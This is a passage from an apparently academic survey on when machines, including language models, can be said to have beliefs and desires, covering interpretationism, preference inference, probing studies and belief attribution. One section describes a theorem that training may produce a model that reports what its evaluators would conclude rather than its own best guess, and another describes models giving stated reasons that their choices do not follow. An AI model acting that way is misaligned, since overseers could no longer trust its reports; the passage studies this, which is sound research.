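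However, Chalmers's reply doesn't affect the theorem about teleo-environments, because a policy already specifies what the system would do after every possible history. A rock that would stay put whatever happened has a deterministic policy, and this policy is the only optimal one in the corresponding test.

The reply also doesn't rule out a constant interpretation map, which assigns the same belief to all of a machine's states. For example, we could interpret every state of the counter that goes up for heads and down for tails as giving a probability of 0.7 to today being Tuesday, on a model in which the day has no effect on the coin. Bayes' theorem then requires the belief to stay at 0.7 after any toss, and it does. The same would hold from any other state and for any other sequence of tosses, so all the counterfactual transitions are correct.

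*Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection to Putnam. Engineers fix the mapping from a processor's voltages to bits before anyone runs a program, but Putnam's observer has to know what the rock did before he can group its states. Requiring the mapping to be fixed in advance doesn't rule out a constant map, though, because we can fix one before the counter receives any tosses.

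A better way to exclude the constant map would be to require that a system's beliefs vary with what it senses. This draws on McCarthy's point that an informative ascription has to distinguish some states from others. The requirement would also exclude the robot that always thinks its situation is hopeless. But it wouldn't exclude the test that makes a robot follow an arbitrary policy if the robot's actions depend on its sensor readings, because what the robot supposedly believes it must do next would then change with those readings too.

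### The same behaviour from different beliefs

McGregor and colleagues also consider how the attributed beliefs should change as the robot acts and receives new readings. In their example, the first step brings success and leads to environment X with probability 0.9, and otherwise leads to environment Y. The robot can't tell which environment it is in, but success requires a different action in each.

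For example, suppose the robot presses a button in the dark that has a 0.9 probability of delivering a can. If the button works, pulling the left-hand lever will deliver a second can. If it doesn't, pulling the right-hand lever will deliver the first. The robot's goal is to deliver at least one can, so it should pull the right-hand lever, which guarantees one. Pulling the left-hand lever would leave the probability at 0.9.

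When the robot pulls that lever, the evidence from its sensors gives it reason to think that the button probably worked. A robot that believed this, and whose goal was to deliver a can from now on, would pull the left-hand lever instead. So if we attribute that goal to the robot, it is acting as if it were certain that the button had failed.

McGregor and colleagues call this updating *value-laden filtering*. The attributed beliefs reflect the robot's actions and sensor readings, but also assume that success has not yet occurred. The robot has no evidence for this assumption, which may well be false. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for one teleo-environment remains optimal for the updated version. If the robot could do better in the cases where it hadn't yet succeeded, it could have planned from the start to do so, and its original policy wouldn't have been optimal. The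 cases where it has already succeeded make no difference, because further successes don't count.

They also show that ordinary Bayesian updating is enough if the theorist attributes a slightly different environment, in which the success signal can occur only once. The robot can then believe with probability 0.9 that the button worked. It pulls the right-hand lever because, if the button did work, it has nothing left to gain. So the same action fits both a robot that is certain the button failed and one that thinks it probably worked, because a difference in what counts as success makes up for the difference in belief.

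Expected utility allows the same trade-off between belief and desire. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of *p(s) · u(a, s)* over the possible states *s*, where *p(s)* is the probability of the state and *u(a, s)* is the utility of the action in that state. Only the products affect the sum, so if we halve the probability of a state and double all the utilities in it, every action keeps the same expected utility.

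Suppose the robot has time to search only one place, and it goes to A. Here are two explanations.

| | Probability that the can is at A / B | Value of finding it at A / B | Expected value of searching A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.8 / 0.2 | 10 / 10 | 8 / 2 |
| Second explanation | 0.5 / 0.5 | 16 / 4 | 8 / 2 |

On the first explanation, the robot thinks the can is probably at A and values it equally in either place. On the second, it has no idea where the can is but would much rather find it at A. Any other probabilities *q(s)* would explain the same choices if we replaced each utility with *p(s) · u(a, s) / q(s)*, provided that *q(s)* is never zero where *p(s)* is positive. Maximin allows a similar substitution, as in the umbrella example. McGregor and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Hausman for the general point that we can't infer an agent's preferences from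 its choices without knowing its beliefs, or infer its beliefs without knowing something about what it values.

We can block this exchange by insisting that the can has the same value wherever the robot finds it. But the robot's beliefs may still not be unique, because we could also assume a different rule for how it chooses. Zynda (2000) pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that preferences that satisfy the conditions of a representation theorem also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected utility framework.

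In an invented example, we can square the first explanation's probabilities to get degrees of belief of 0.64 and 0.04. These add up to 0.68, so they aren't probabilities, which must add up to 1. But if the robot takes the square root of each one before multiplying it by the utility, it makes exactly the same choices as before. Zynda concluded that being representable as having probabilities is not necessarily the same as having them.

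This isn't obviously a difference in what the robot believes. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft reply, raises the question of whether such alternatives are different psychological models or merely notational variants. The squares look like a change of notation, since we can convert them back into probabilities, much as we can convert Fahrenheit into Celsius. The two explanations in the table are harder to dismiss as notation, because on one the robot thinks the can is four times as likely to be at A as at B, and on the other it thinks the two are equally likely.

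### Goals and mistakes

So far the robot has always chosen well given its beliefs and desires. People often don't, and an observer who allows for mistakes has even more freedom in which beliefs and desires to attribute. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how far one can infer what people want from what they do without assuming they are rational.

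Their observer knows the environment and a person's complete policy *π*. She explains the policy with a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The pair fits the policy if *p(R) = π*.

Any reward function fits any policy *π*, because some planner would produce *π* from those rewards. The robot that heads for the can could want the can, or it could want to crash into walls and have a planner that leads it to cans instead. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and some of its ambiguities disappear if we observe an optimal agent in enough different environments. This ambiguity remains because the observer already knows everything the agent would do.

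A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. They then described three absurd explanations that are always about as simple as any other:

- The planner ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy, and every reward is zero. The robot wants nothing.
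- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the robot actually does and 0 for everything else. The robot wants to do exactly what it does.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the robot does and 0 for everything else. The robot hates everything it does and always makes the worst choice.

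Applying the simplest explanation's planner to its reward function yields the policy, and a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations above. So none of the three can be much longer than the simplest explanation.

We can also reverse any sensible explanation. Instead of saying that the robot wants cans and is fairly good at finding them, we can say that it wants to avoid cans and is correspondingly bad at avoiding them. The two explanations are about equally simple, since a program that looks for the lowest number can be as short as one that looks for the highest.

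These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language with a very short code for the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time along with its length, but found that similar absurd explanations still do well. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations above, but should still allow mixtures of them. In one such mixture, the robot wants nothing in half of its possible situations and wants to do exactly what it does in the others.

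They also argued, without proving it, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. For example, people have a bias called *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also depend on judgements that the behaviour doesn't settle. In one study they cite, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

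This argument is less convincing for a simple machine. If the robot's programmer wrote a goal and a search procedure, the shortest program for its policy may well contain both. The claim that the robot wants nothing would then have a short description because that description contains the sensible explanation. But the reversed explanation would still be as simple as the sensible one.

A helper that misjudges what someone wants can serve them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, so the helper can't rule out this one.

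### What could narrow the choice

To explain behaviour, an observer has to specify beliefs, desires and a way of choosing. The results differ because each leaves different parts of this explanation open.

| | Beliefs about the environment | Desires | Way of choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brafman and Tennenholtz | Open | Given | Given | Some policies fit no beliefs |
| McGregor and colleagues | Open | Open | Optimal | Every policy fits some beliefs and goal |
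| Armstrong and Mindermann | Given | Open | Open | Every policy fits any desires |

We can address this by fixing more of the explanation beforehand. If we already know that the robot wants the can equally in either place, and that it maximises expected utility, we can exclude both the second explanation in the robot example and the imaginary test that penalises every departure from the policy. But we need a source for this knowledge, such as the designer's purpose. Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as given instead. This keeps the observer from inventing strange surroundings, but makes it hard to attribute to the agent false beliefs about how the world works.

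McCarthy's criterion of economy rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone that never does anything. Applied to people, the same preference for simple explanations could lead us to conclude that they want nothing. The reversed explanation also remains available however much behaviour we observe, although McCarthy hoped that rival interpretations would be as rare as rival solutions to a long cryptogram. Economy is still useful if we first consider only roughly rational planners and then look for the simplest goal, but the result depends heavily on the assumption of rationality.

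The imaginary test is excluded if attributing beliefs must improve prediction, because the theorist has to write everything the robot would do into the description of the test and so gets no new predictions from it. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework also can't determine which of the permissible attributions is better or more natural. They suspect that explaining a real agent by its belief that it must act exactly as it does will rarely, if ever, be fruitful. Their theorem is therefore a strong objection to counting a system as a believer whenever its behaviour is optimal for something, but a much weaker objection to Dennett.

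Predictive gain depends on the observer's priors, and it helps more with the problem that every system might qualify as having beliefs than with the problem that a system's beliefs might not be unique. The robot pulls the same lever whether it is certain the button failed or thinks the button probably worked, so neither attribution predicts the action better than the other.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may provide the answer, though they say they have only begun to explore it. They compare a policy only with others that satisfy some constraint, such as a limit on memory. Their companion paper adapts a well-known problem about an absent-minded driver who wants to turn off a motorway at the second exit. All the exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has passed any. If he turns with probability *t* at each exit, he succeeds with probability *(1 − t)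 · t*, which is highest when *t* is 1/2. So the only optimal policy among those without memory can be a random one.

The driver's attributed beliefs, however, don't update by value-laden filtering. Once he has passed the first exit, the updated problem is to turn at the next one, and he would do better to turn with a probability above 1/2. But he has no memory, so he still turns with probability 1/2.

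Limiting the policies in this way doesn't remove the trivial attributions, because a policy that is the only optimal one among all policies is also the only optimal one in any smaller group that contains it. We could instead limit how complex the attributed environment may be, on the grounds that a small machine can't have a complicated picture of the world, but the limit would have to be stricter than the complexity of the machine itself. For a deterministic robot with ten internal states, the imaginary test needs only eleven states. Ten track what the robot should do next, and one represents the hopeless situation after it does something else. A limit that strict could also exclude sensible beliefs about complicated surroundings.

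Causal tests like those of Kenton and colleagues exclude systems, such as the rock in the pipe, that wouldn't adapt if their actions had different effects. They can also help with uniqueness. Suppose we put cans at both A and B, where the robot can see them. Under the first explanation in the robot example, the robot is indifferent between the cans, while under the second it prefers the one at A. This experiment assumes that having two cans doesn't change the value of a can at either place. As before, the robot must also be able to detect the changes we make.

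But no experiment of this kind can rule out the reversed explanation. If we move the can and the robot follows it, we could still say that the robot wants to avoid cans and is failing again. The planner already covers what the robot would do in the new situation.

Inspecting a system's inner structure can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose.

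They describe two simple programs that Alice could be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that knowing which program she follows tells us what she wants and believes only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. An engineer could check some of this without relying on the names, by tracing whether the estimate depends on the cards or on Bob. But the engineer would still have to assume that the final step serves Alice's desires, since someone who wanted to lose but always acted against her own wishes could also follow the first program.

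Inner structure also matters for distinguishing between beliefs that describe the same state of the world, which the teleo-environment framework can't do. McGregor and colleagues note that someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that squaring the number of biscuits gives 49. The framework treats these beliefs as the same, but a representationalist can say that the person has stored the first and has not yet worked out the second. McGregor and colleagues connect this limitation with their framework ignoring how a system processes information, which seems important for explaining the system's delays and errors. They expect that accounting for such differences would need significant additional formal machinery.

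People do often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they can't have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Lewis's Principle of Charity is one such assumption. It rules out the reversed explanation of Karl because it requires Karl to want roughly what we think he ought to want. This is reasonable to assume about another human, whose needs and upbringing resemble ours, but we need a separate reason to assume it about a machine.

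## Language models as a test case

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject much as someone with beliefs would, although nobody programmed beliefs into them. Researchers can also record and alter every number a model computes, which they can't do with a person.

A language model takes a text divided into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, which the model revises in a series of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called *attention* moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list separately. These lists, the model's *activations*, differ for every text,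 while its *weights*, the settings that training produced, stay the same. To write a reply, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A *probe* is a separate, usually simple classifier that takes some of a model's activations as input, but not the text. Researchers run the model on sentences they have labelled true or false, then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reached 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous truths and lies, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model. In later layers, either the information had disappeared or a simple classifier could no longer separate it. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore have computed the information needed for the right one a few layers earlier.

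A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about truth, but that isn't enough for belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything about it.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what more a state has to do to count as a belief. They argue that the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly for language models. An experimenter can learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting them choose which of the two would win them a pound, but she can't pay a model, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. So they propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences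 as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They give four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions whose answers the model ought to know. If beliefs help explain why models perform so well, many of those beliefs have to be true. Lewis's Principle of Charity is less strict, since it allows Karl the errors we would have made given his evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a system trained on much of the internet should believe. Requiring truth instead limits the tests to settled facts, so researchers can't check a probe with a sentence like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though a probe's readings would be most interesting on such sentences.

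*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If the probe finds the model confident that Paris is in France, it should also find the model doubtful that Paris is not in France. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. The method should also work on compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

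*Uniformity* requires the same state, decoded in the same way, to track truth about cities, numbers and any other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use the decoding method that worked for cities to find out what it believed about medicine.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output. To test for use, the computer scientists Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true. They then shifted the models' activations from the side associated with truth to the one associated with falsehood and checked whether the answers got worse.

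A state can meet one condition and fail another. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but the set contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. Whatever the original probes had found was accurate on the first set of facts but not coherent.

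Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They found two truth-related directions in the activations, one of which reverses when a sentence is negated. In a simplified version, each sentence gets two numbers.

| Sentence | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

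The first number is positive for every true sentence. The second matches it on affirmative sentences, so training a probe only on those gives no basis for choosing between the two. If the probe uses the second number, it classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated sentence incorrectly. If it adds the two numbers, both negated sentences score 0, and it does no better than chance on them.

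Negations are easy to add to a test set, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. "True and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" pick out nearly the same sentences as "true" in any list of settled facts. They are also fairly coherent, so a method that searches for coherent states without labels may find one of them instead of truth.

The four conditions apply to a language model at a single point in time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should change, which is all that Virgo and colleagues' consistency condition covers. A state could meet all four conditions and still respond to new evidence in a way that no Bayesian model would fit.

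### Tests of the conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions together. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the *residual stream* (the running list of numbers that each layer adds to) and on single *attention heads* (the units that carry out attention within a layer). Large models did well on accuracy and also on use, since pushing the activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate.

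Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play roughly the right role. That seems fair, though it is awkward that the models are weakest on coherence, because for Davidson, states that don't largely cohere with one another aren't beliefs. The uniformity result also needs some care, because training a probe on many subjects pushes it towards whatever they share, and the model might still rely mostly on narrower states that the probe has learned to ignore.

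Another test of use is how a model handles its own mistakes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models can retract wrong answers but rarely do. Pushing a model's activations along a direction associated with belief changed whether it retracted an answer, and the same direction still influenced retraction after further training. This is better evidence of belief than a changed reply to "true or false?", because the same state affects a second kind of behaviour. People use their beliefs for many purposes, so a state that affected only answers to quiz questions would be a poor candidate for a belief.

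A negative result can mean that the probe missed information in the model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared two kinds of probe on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A linear probe predicted the model's final answer with 31.85% accuracy, while an *attention probe*, which learns which positions in the text to draw on, reached 87.98%. An identical probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, so the attention probe was probably reading the answer from the activations rather than computing it.

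However, these probes predicted what the model would say. A model could give an answer that it represents as false, in which case a probe that accurately predicted the answer would not reliably show what the model believes.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that listing the features of belief and then looking for an internal state that has them is too fragile a method. One of their worries is that researchers tend to find the concepts they bring with them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board, and their probes recovered the contents of the 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7%. But Friedman and Duede note that the results are very different if one classifies the positions by whose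 turn it is instead of by colour.

They worry mainly that probes can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Like beliefs, accepted claims guide action, have to fit together to some extent and can concern any subject, but they also depend on the practical stakes. When the lawyer decides whether to lend the client money, she may stop treating him as innocent although she has learned nothing new about the case.

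Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with a model's behaviour in many settings, varying the prompts, the tools available and the length of the conversation. They compare this with research on electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another. Biologists had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. They then applied signals like these and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

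One of the language model examples in "Grounding and Adequacy" is an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. A model first stated its view on a question, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and made a related choice, such as which kind of cutlery to use. After it debated the question or read about it, both its stated view and its choices had often shifted.

The point about acceptance is a good one, because none of the four conditions mentions stakes. But it is a stronger objection to the experiments researchers have run so far than to probes themselves. A researcher could keep the evidence the same, change what depends on the answer, and take a probe reading each time. If the model acted more cautiously but the reading stayed the same, the model would seem to have kept its belief and changed its plan, whereas a reading that changed with the stakes would seem to reflect acceptance.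 Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself.

Behaviour is also hard to interpret, since different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same actions. The shift that Geng and colleagues observed could mean that the model changed its mind, took up a role in the debate, or accepted the new view only for the rest of the conversation. Friedman and Duede reply that we can describe the result without mentioning beliefs. Such a description is enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model after a long conversation, but it leaves the adequacy question unanswered.

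Some behavioural tests are closer to Brafman and Tennenholtz's method. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between pairs of profiles with graded attributes, to test whether the choices follow a systematic structure or the models merely imitate reasons. A model might say that safety mattered most even though its choices consistently followed price. An observer who had only its explanations would then ascribe the wrong preferences to it.

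### Honest answers and approved answers

If people could train a model to report its beliefs honestly, they could find out what it believes by asking it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one large class of training methods can't guarantee honest reports.

The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same reports but can't observe whether the sun was shining, so sunshine is *latent* for them, and their feedback can't depend on it directly. Suppose they judge answers about sunshine by what the measurements suggest, and their judgments happen to be right throughout training. One system could learn to report its best guess about the sunshine, and another could learn to report whatever the developers would conclude from the measurements.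 Both would have all their answers marked correct. If someone later puts a heater next to the thermometer, and the system has information about it that the developers lack, the first system may answer that the day was dull while the second answers that it was sunny.

The theorem concerns training strategies that are indifferent between *robustly capable* agents, whose policies remain optimal however the probabilities in their environment change. Any such strategy may fail to produce an honest agent and instead produce one that simulates the evaluators, even if every evaluation during training was correct. The proof represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings. It assumes that feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, and that the training strategy depends only on the agent's behaviour.

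The theorem doesn't show that honest systems are impossible or even rare. Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can, under certain conditions, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly during training. But developers can't be certain from behaviour alone how the agent will answer afterwards. The theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect an agent's internals and select for honesty. However, a probe trained on the developers' labels faces a similar problem, because "the sun was shining" and "the developers would say that the sun was shining" fit those labels equally well. Distinguishing the two requires cases where the developers would be wrong.

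The theorem assumes that the agent has beliefs. The system that tells the developers what they expect to hear may still know that the day was dull.

### Truth as a standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues consider an argument that some language models have no beliefs even if their states represent the world. According to the argument, a false belief is defective whatever benefits it brings, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't one. So a state counts as a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness.

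The first stage of training, *pre-training*, adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text better. According to the argument, the model's internal states are therefore correct if they help to predict the text. A true picture of the world will often help, but if a simpler, false picture would predict the text better, the false one would meet this standard. On this view, nothing in the model is defective merely because it is false, so nothing in it is a belief.

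This argument applies only to models that have had no other training. Most chatbots also go through *fine-tuning*, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the ratings reward truthfulness, truth can become part of the standard for the model's states, and those states can become beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs violates norms of rationality, but a toaster can't be irrational because no such norms apply to it. They propose a measure of how strongly a model believes something, based on the probabilities it gives to the next token, and conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models but not to others. So anyone who calls a model irrational for contradicting itself must first show that it is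 the kind of model that has beliefs.

The line Hofweber and colleagues draw between pre-training and fine-tuning is hard to justify. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but we don't conclude that a belief about a leopard is correct if it leads to more children. A teleological theorist would say that selection gave the belief the function of indicating leopards because doing so was useful. Training could likewise give a state in a pre-trained model the function of indicating facts about cities because that was useful for predicting text. If only the ultimate target of training counts, fine-tuning doesn't clearly make truth a standard. Raters reward answers they judge to be truthful, so the target may be their approval. Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why truth can become a standard through raters' approval but not through text prediction.

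### Learning about the world from text

Some critics think a model that has only read text can't represent anything outside the text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to imitate one of the islanders well enough to make small talk with the other. But when the other islander invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has never seen a catapult or anything like one.

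*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) gives several replies. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model's states, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. A state can also represent something that didn't cause it. For example, a falling barometer represents a coming storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Finally, a capable reader could form hypotheses about whatever produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see.

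The first reply is weak on its own, because a state that cats affect only through writing could represent the writing instead of the cats. The third reply has some experimental support. Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by hidden processes. The geometry of the activations matched the beliefs that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have about the hidden states. In effect, the researchers found an interpretation map by measurement. However, they knew which beliefs to look for because they had designed the hidden processes. Nobody has a comparable description of the processes that produce the text on the internet.

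The objection also doesn't apply to every model. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that many current models process images as well as text, and can represent pictures of cats and the word "cat" in the same space.

Another objection is that models only repeat what they have memorised, which would make them rather like Block's machine. In an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, a small model learning a type of arithmetic first memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing poorly on new ones. After much more training, it had learned a general method, did well on new examples and had lost the parts that stored the answers. The Othello model also coped with positions it could not have memorised. Every game starts with one of four moves, and a model trained on games without one of these openings played equally well in games that began with it.

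Researchers have suggested that the Othello model computes its next move from the board position using thousands of narrow rules, with no general strategy. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour less psychological, but they hold that language models do have robust internal representations.

### Desire and action

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less certain that language models have the dispositions to act that desires require. On an interpretationist view, a system has no desires if its behaviour is too disorganised to promote any goal.

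Some of the evidence comes from games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer after it had played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this sort of adjustment suggests that models can use game theory. But it isn't strong evidence of a goal, since a model that only followed the rule "offer more after playing the responder" would behave the same way.

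Coding agents provide better evidence. These language models use tools such as code editors and can divide a large task into parts, write code, test it and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a fault in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. A list of reactive rules that predicted all of its steps would be very long. The agent also changes what it does when its actions stop having the expected effects, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign of agency. Its weights don't change while it works, so whether it has changed its policy depends again on where the observer separates learning from acting.

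Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications. The user sets the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training creates a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order of priority. The first two don't seem very damaging. Employees also take their goals from other people, and someone who forgot everything each night could still want things during the day. An agent that saves notes for its next session also avoids the second complication. The third is more serious, because slightly rewording a request can change a model's behaviour a lot, making it hard to find one goal that explains both responses.

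They suggest two responses to this instability. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or the model may have a single goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. The second response could explain any inconsistency, so it needs independent support, which probes might provide. If a probe's readings stayed the same across two versions of a question while the model's answers differed, that would be some evidence that the model has a stable belief despite its unstable answers.

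In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident, but about a different kind of system. Their *language agents* store goals, plans and observations as sentences and use a language model to decide what to do next. They argue that these agents have beliefs and desires according to all the main theories. A stored goal such as "finish the report by Friday" can be satisfied or unsatisfied, it affects what the agent does, and the agent tends to do what would achieve the goal if its other stored sentences were true. This comes close to meeting Fodor's conditions. Someone who requires original intentionality could still object that the sentence means what it does only because English speakers use it that way. The stored sentence also has no effect unless the language model interprets it as an instruction, so the desire would belong to the whole system.

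Representationalists can also look for something like an intention inside the language model. Researchers have found that when a model writes a rhyming couplet, its activations contain features related to the final word well before the model reaches it. Iwan Williams argues that such features meet some of the usual conditions for an intention, such as directing action, but lack commitment. If the model has settled on "hat", for example, "cat" continues to influence the line. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a Plan B in mind and choose ways of carrying out Plan A that leave Plan B open. On that view, the influence of "cat" doesn't count against the intention to write "hat", and one would have to see what the model did when its first plan failed.

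### Which entity has the belief

This section has so far treated "the model" as the thing that might have beliefs, but the term could mean the network, one conversation with it, or the character it plays. The same network can take part in thousands of conversations at once, telling a child in one that Father Christmas is on his way and explaining in another that he doesn't exist.

If the network is the believer, its beliefs are presumably stored in its weights, which stay fixed after training. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that someone can believe something only if they are able to change their mind about it in response to strong evidence, but nothing a user says changes the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does learn within a conversation. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues compared GPT-2, an early language model, with a perfect Bayesian reasoner and found that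 it learned from examples in its prompt in a similar way. This learning changes the model's activations. So if Helton is right, the conversation is a better candidate for the believer than the network.

Whether a conversation can be a believer depends partly on how well it holds together. The network runs afresh for each token, but *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that much more than the visible transcript connects these runs. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first hundred, it draws on 64,000 streams of information from earlier positions (8 for each of 80 layers and 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these streams carry belief-like states from token to token, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball. But anyone with the same weights and transcript could recalculate these numbers. So although the conversation may be a good candidate for a believer, it isn't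 tied to one computer or one continuous process in the way a person's beliefs are tied to a brain.

The third candidate is the character. If a user asks a model to play a sailor who thinks the earth is flat, the replies will express the sailor's belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined a simpler case in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A capable model told that Anna believes a red cup is blue will answer "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks it is and "red" when asked what colour it really is. Steele and colleagues trace this to how the model routes information through a slot that both colours share, and identify two separable mechanisms.

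Anna exists only in the story, so she has no beliefs. The model represents her as having one, as a novelist does with a character. If both colours can occupy the same slot, a probe that finds "blue" there may be detecting the belief the model attributes to Anna. In that case, it would be a mistake to ascribe the belief to the model.

A chatbot's assistant is a harder case because it too is partly a character that fine-tuning has taught the network to play. It has no narrator whose views we can compare with its own, and its "beliefs" guide nearly everything the system writes or does with its tools. An interpretationist could reasonably treat the assistant in a particular conversation as the believer. A representationalist would ask whether the states that guide its answers are the same ones that track truth when the network plays another character.

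### Quasi-belief, belief* and belief by degrees

Some philosophers prefer a weaker term that lets people describe these systems without first settling whether they have minds. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes it interpretable as having the corresponding belief. For example, a chatbot that consistently answers and acts as if Riga is the capital of Latvia has the quasi-belief that it is. The term leaves open whether the chatbot also believes it. An interpretationist will think that little or nothing remains to be settled, while Searle would say that everything important is still unsettled.

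The term "quasi-belief" doesn't remove the problem of uniqueness, because behaviour that fits several sets of beliefs also fits the corresponding sets of quasi-beliefs. It doesn't exclude the thermostat or the stone either, unless one adds the requirements that interpretationists already argue about.

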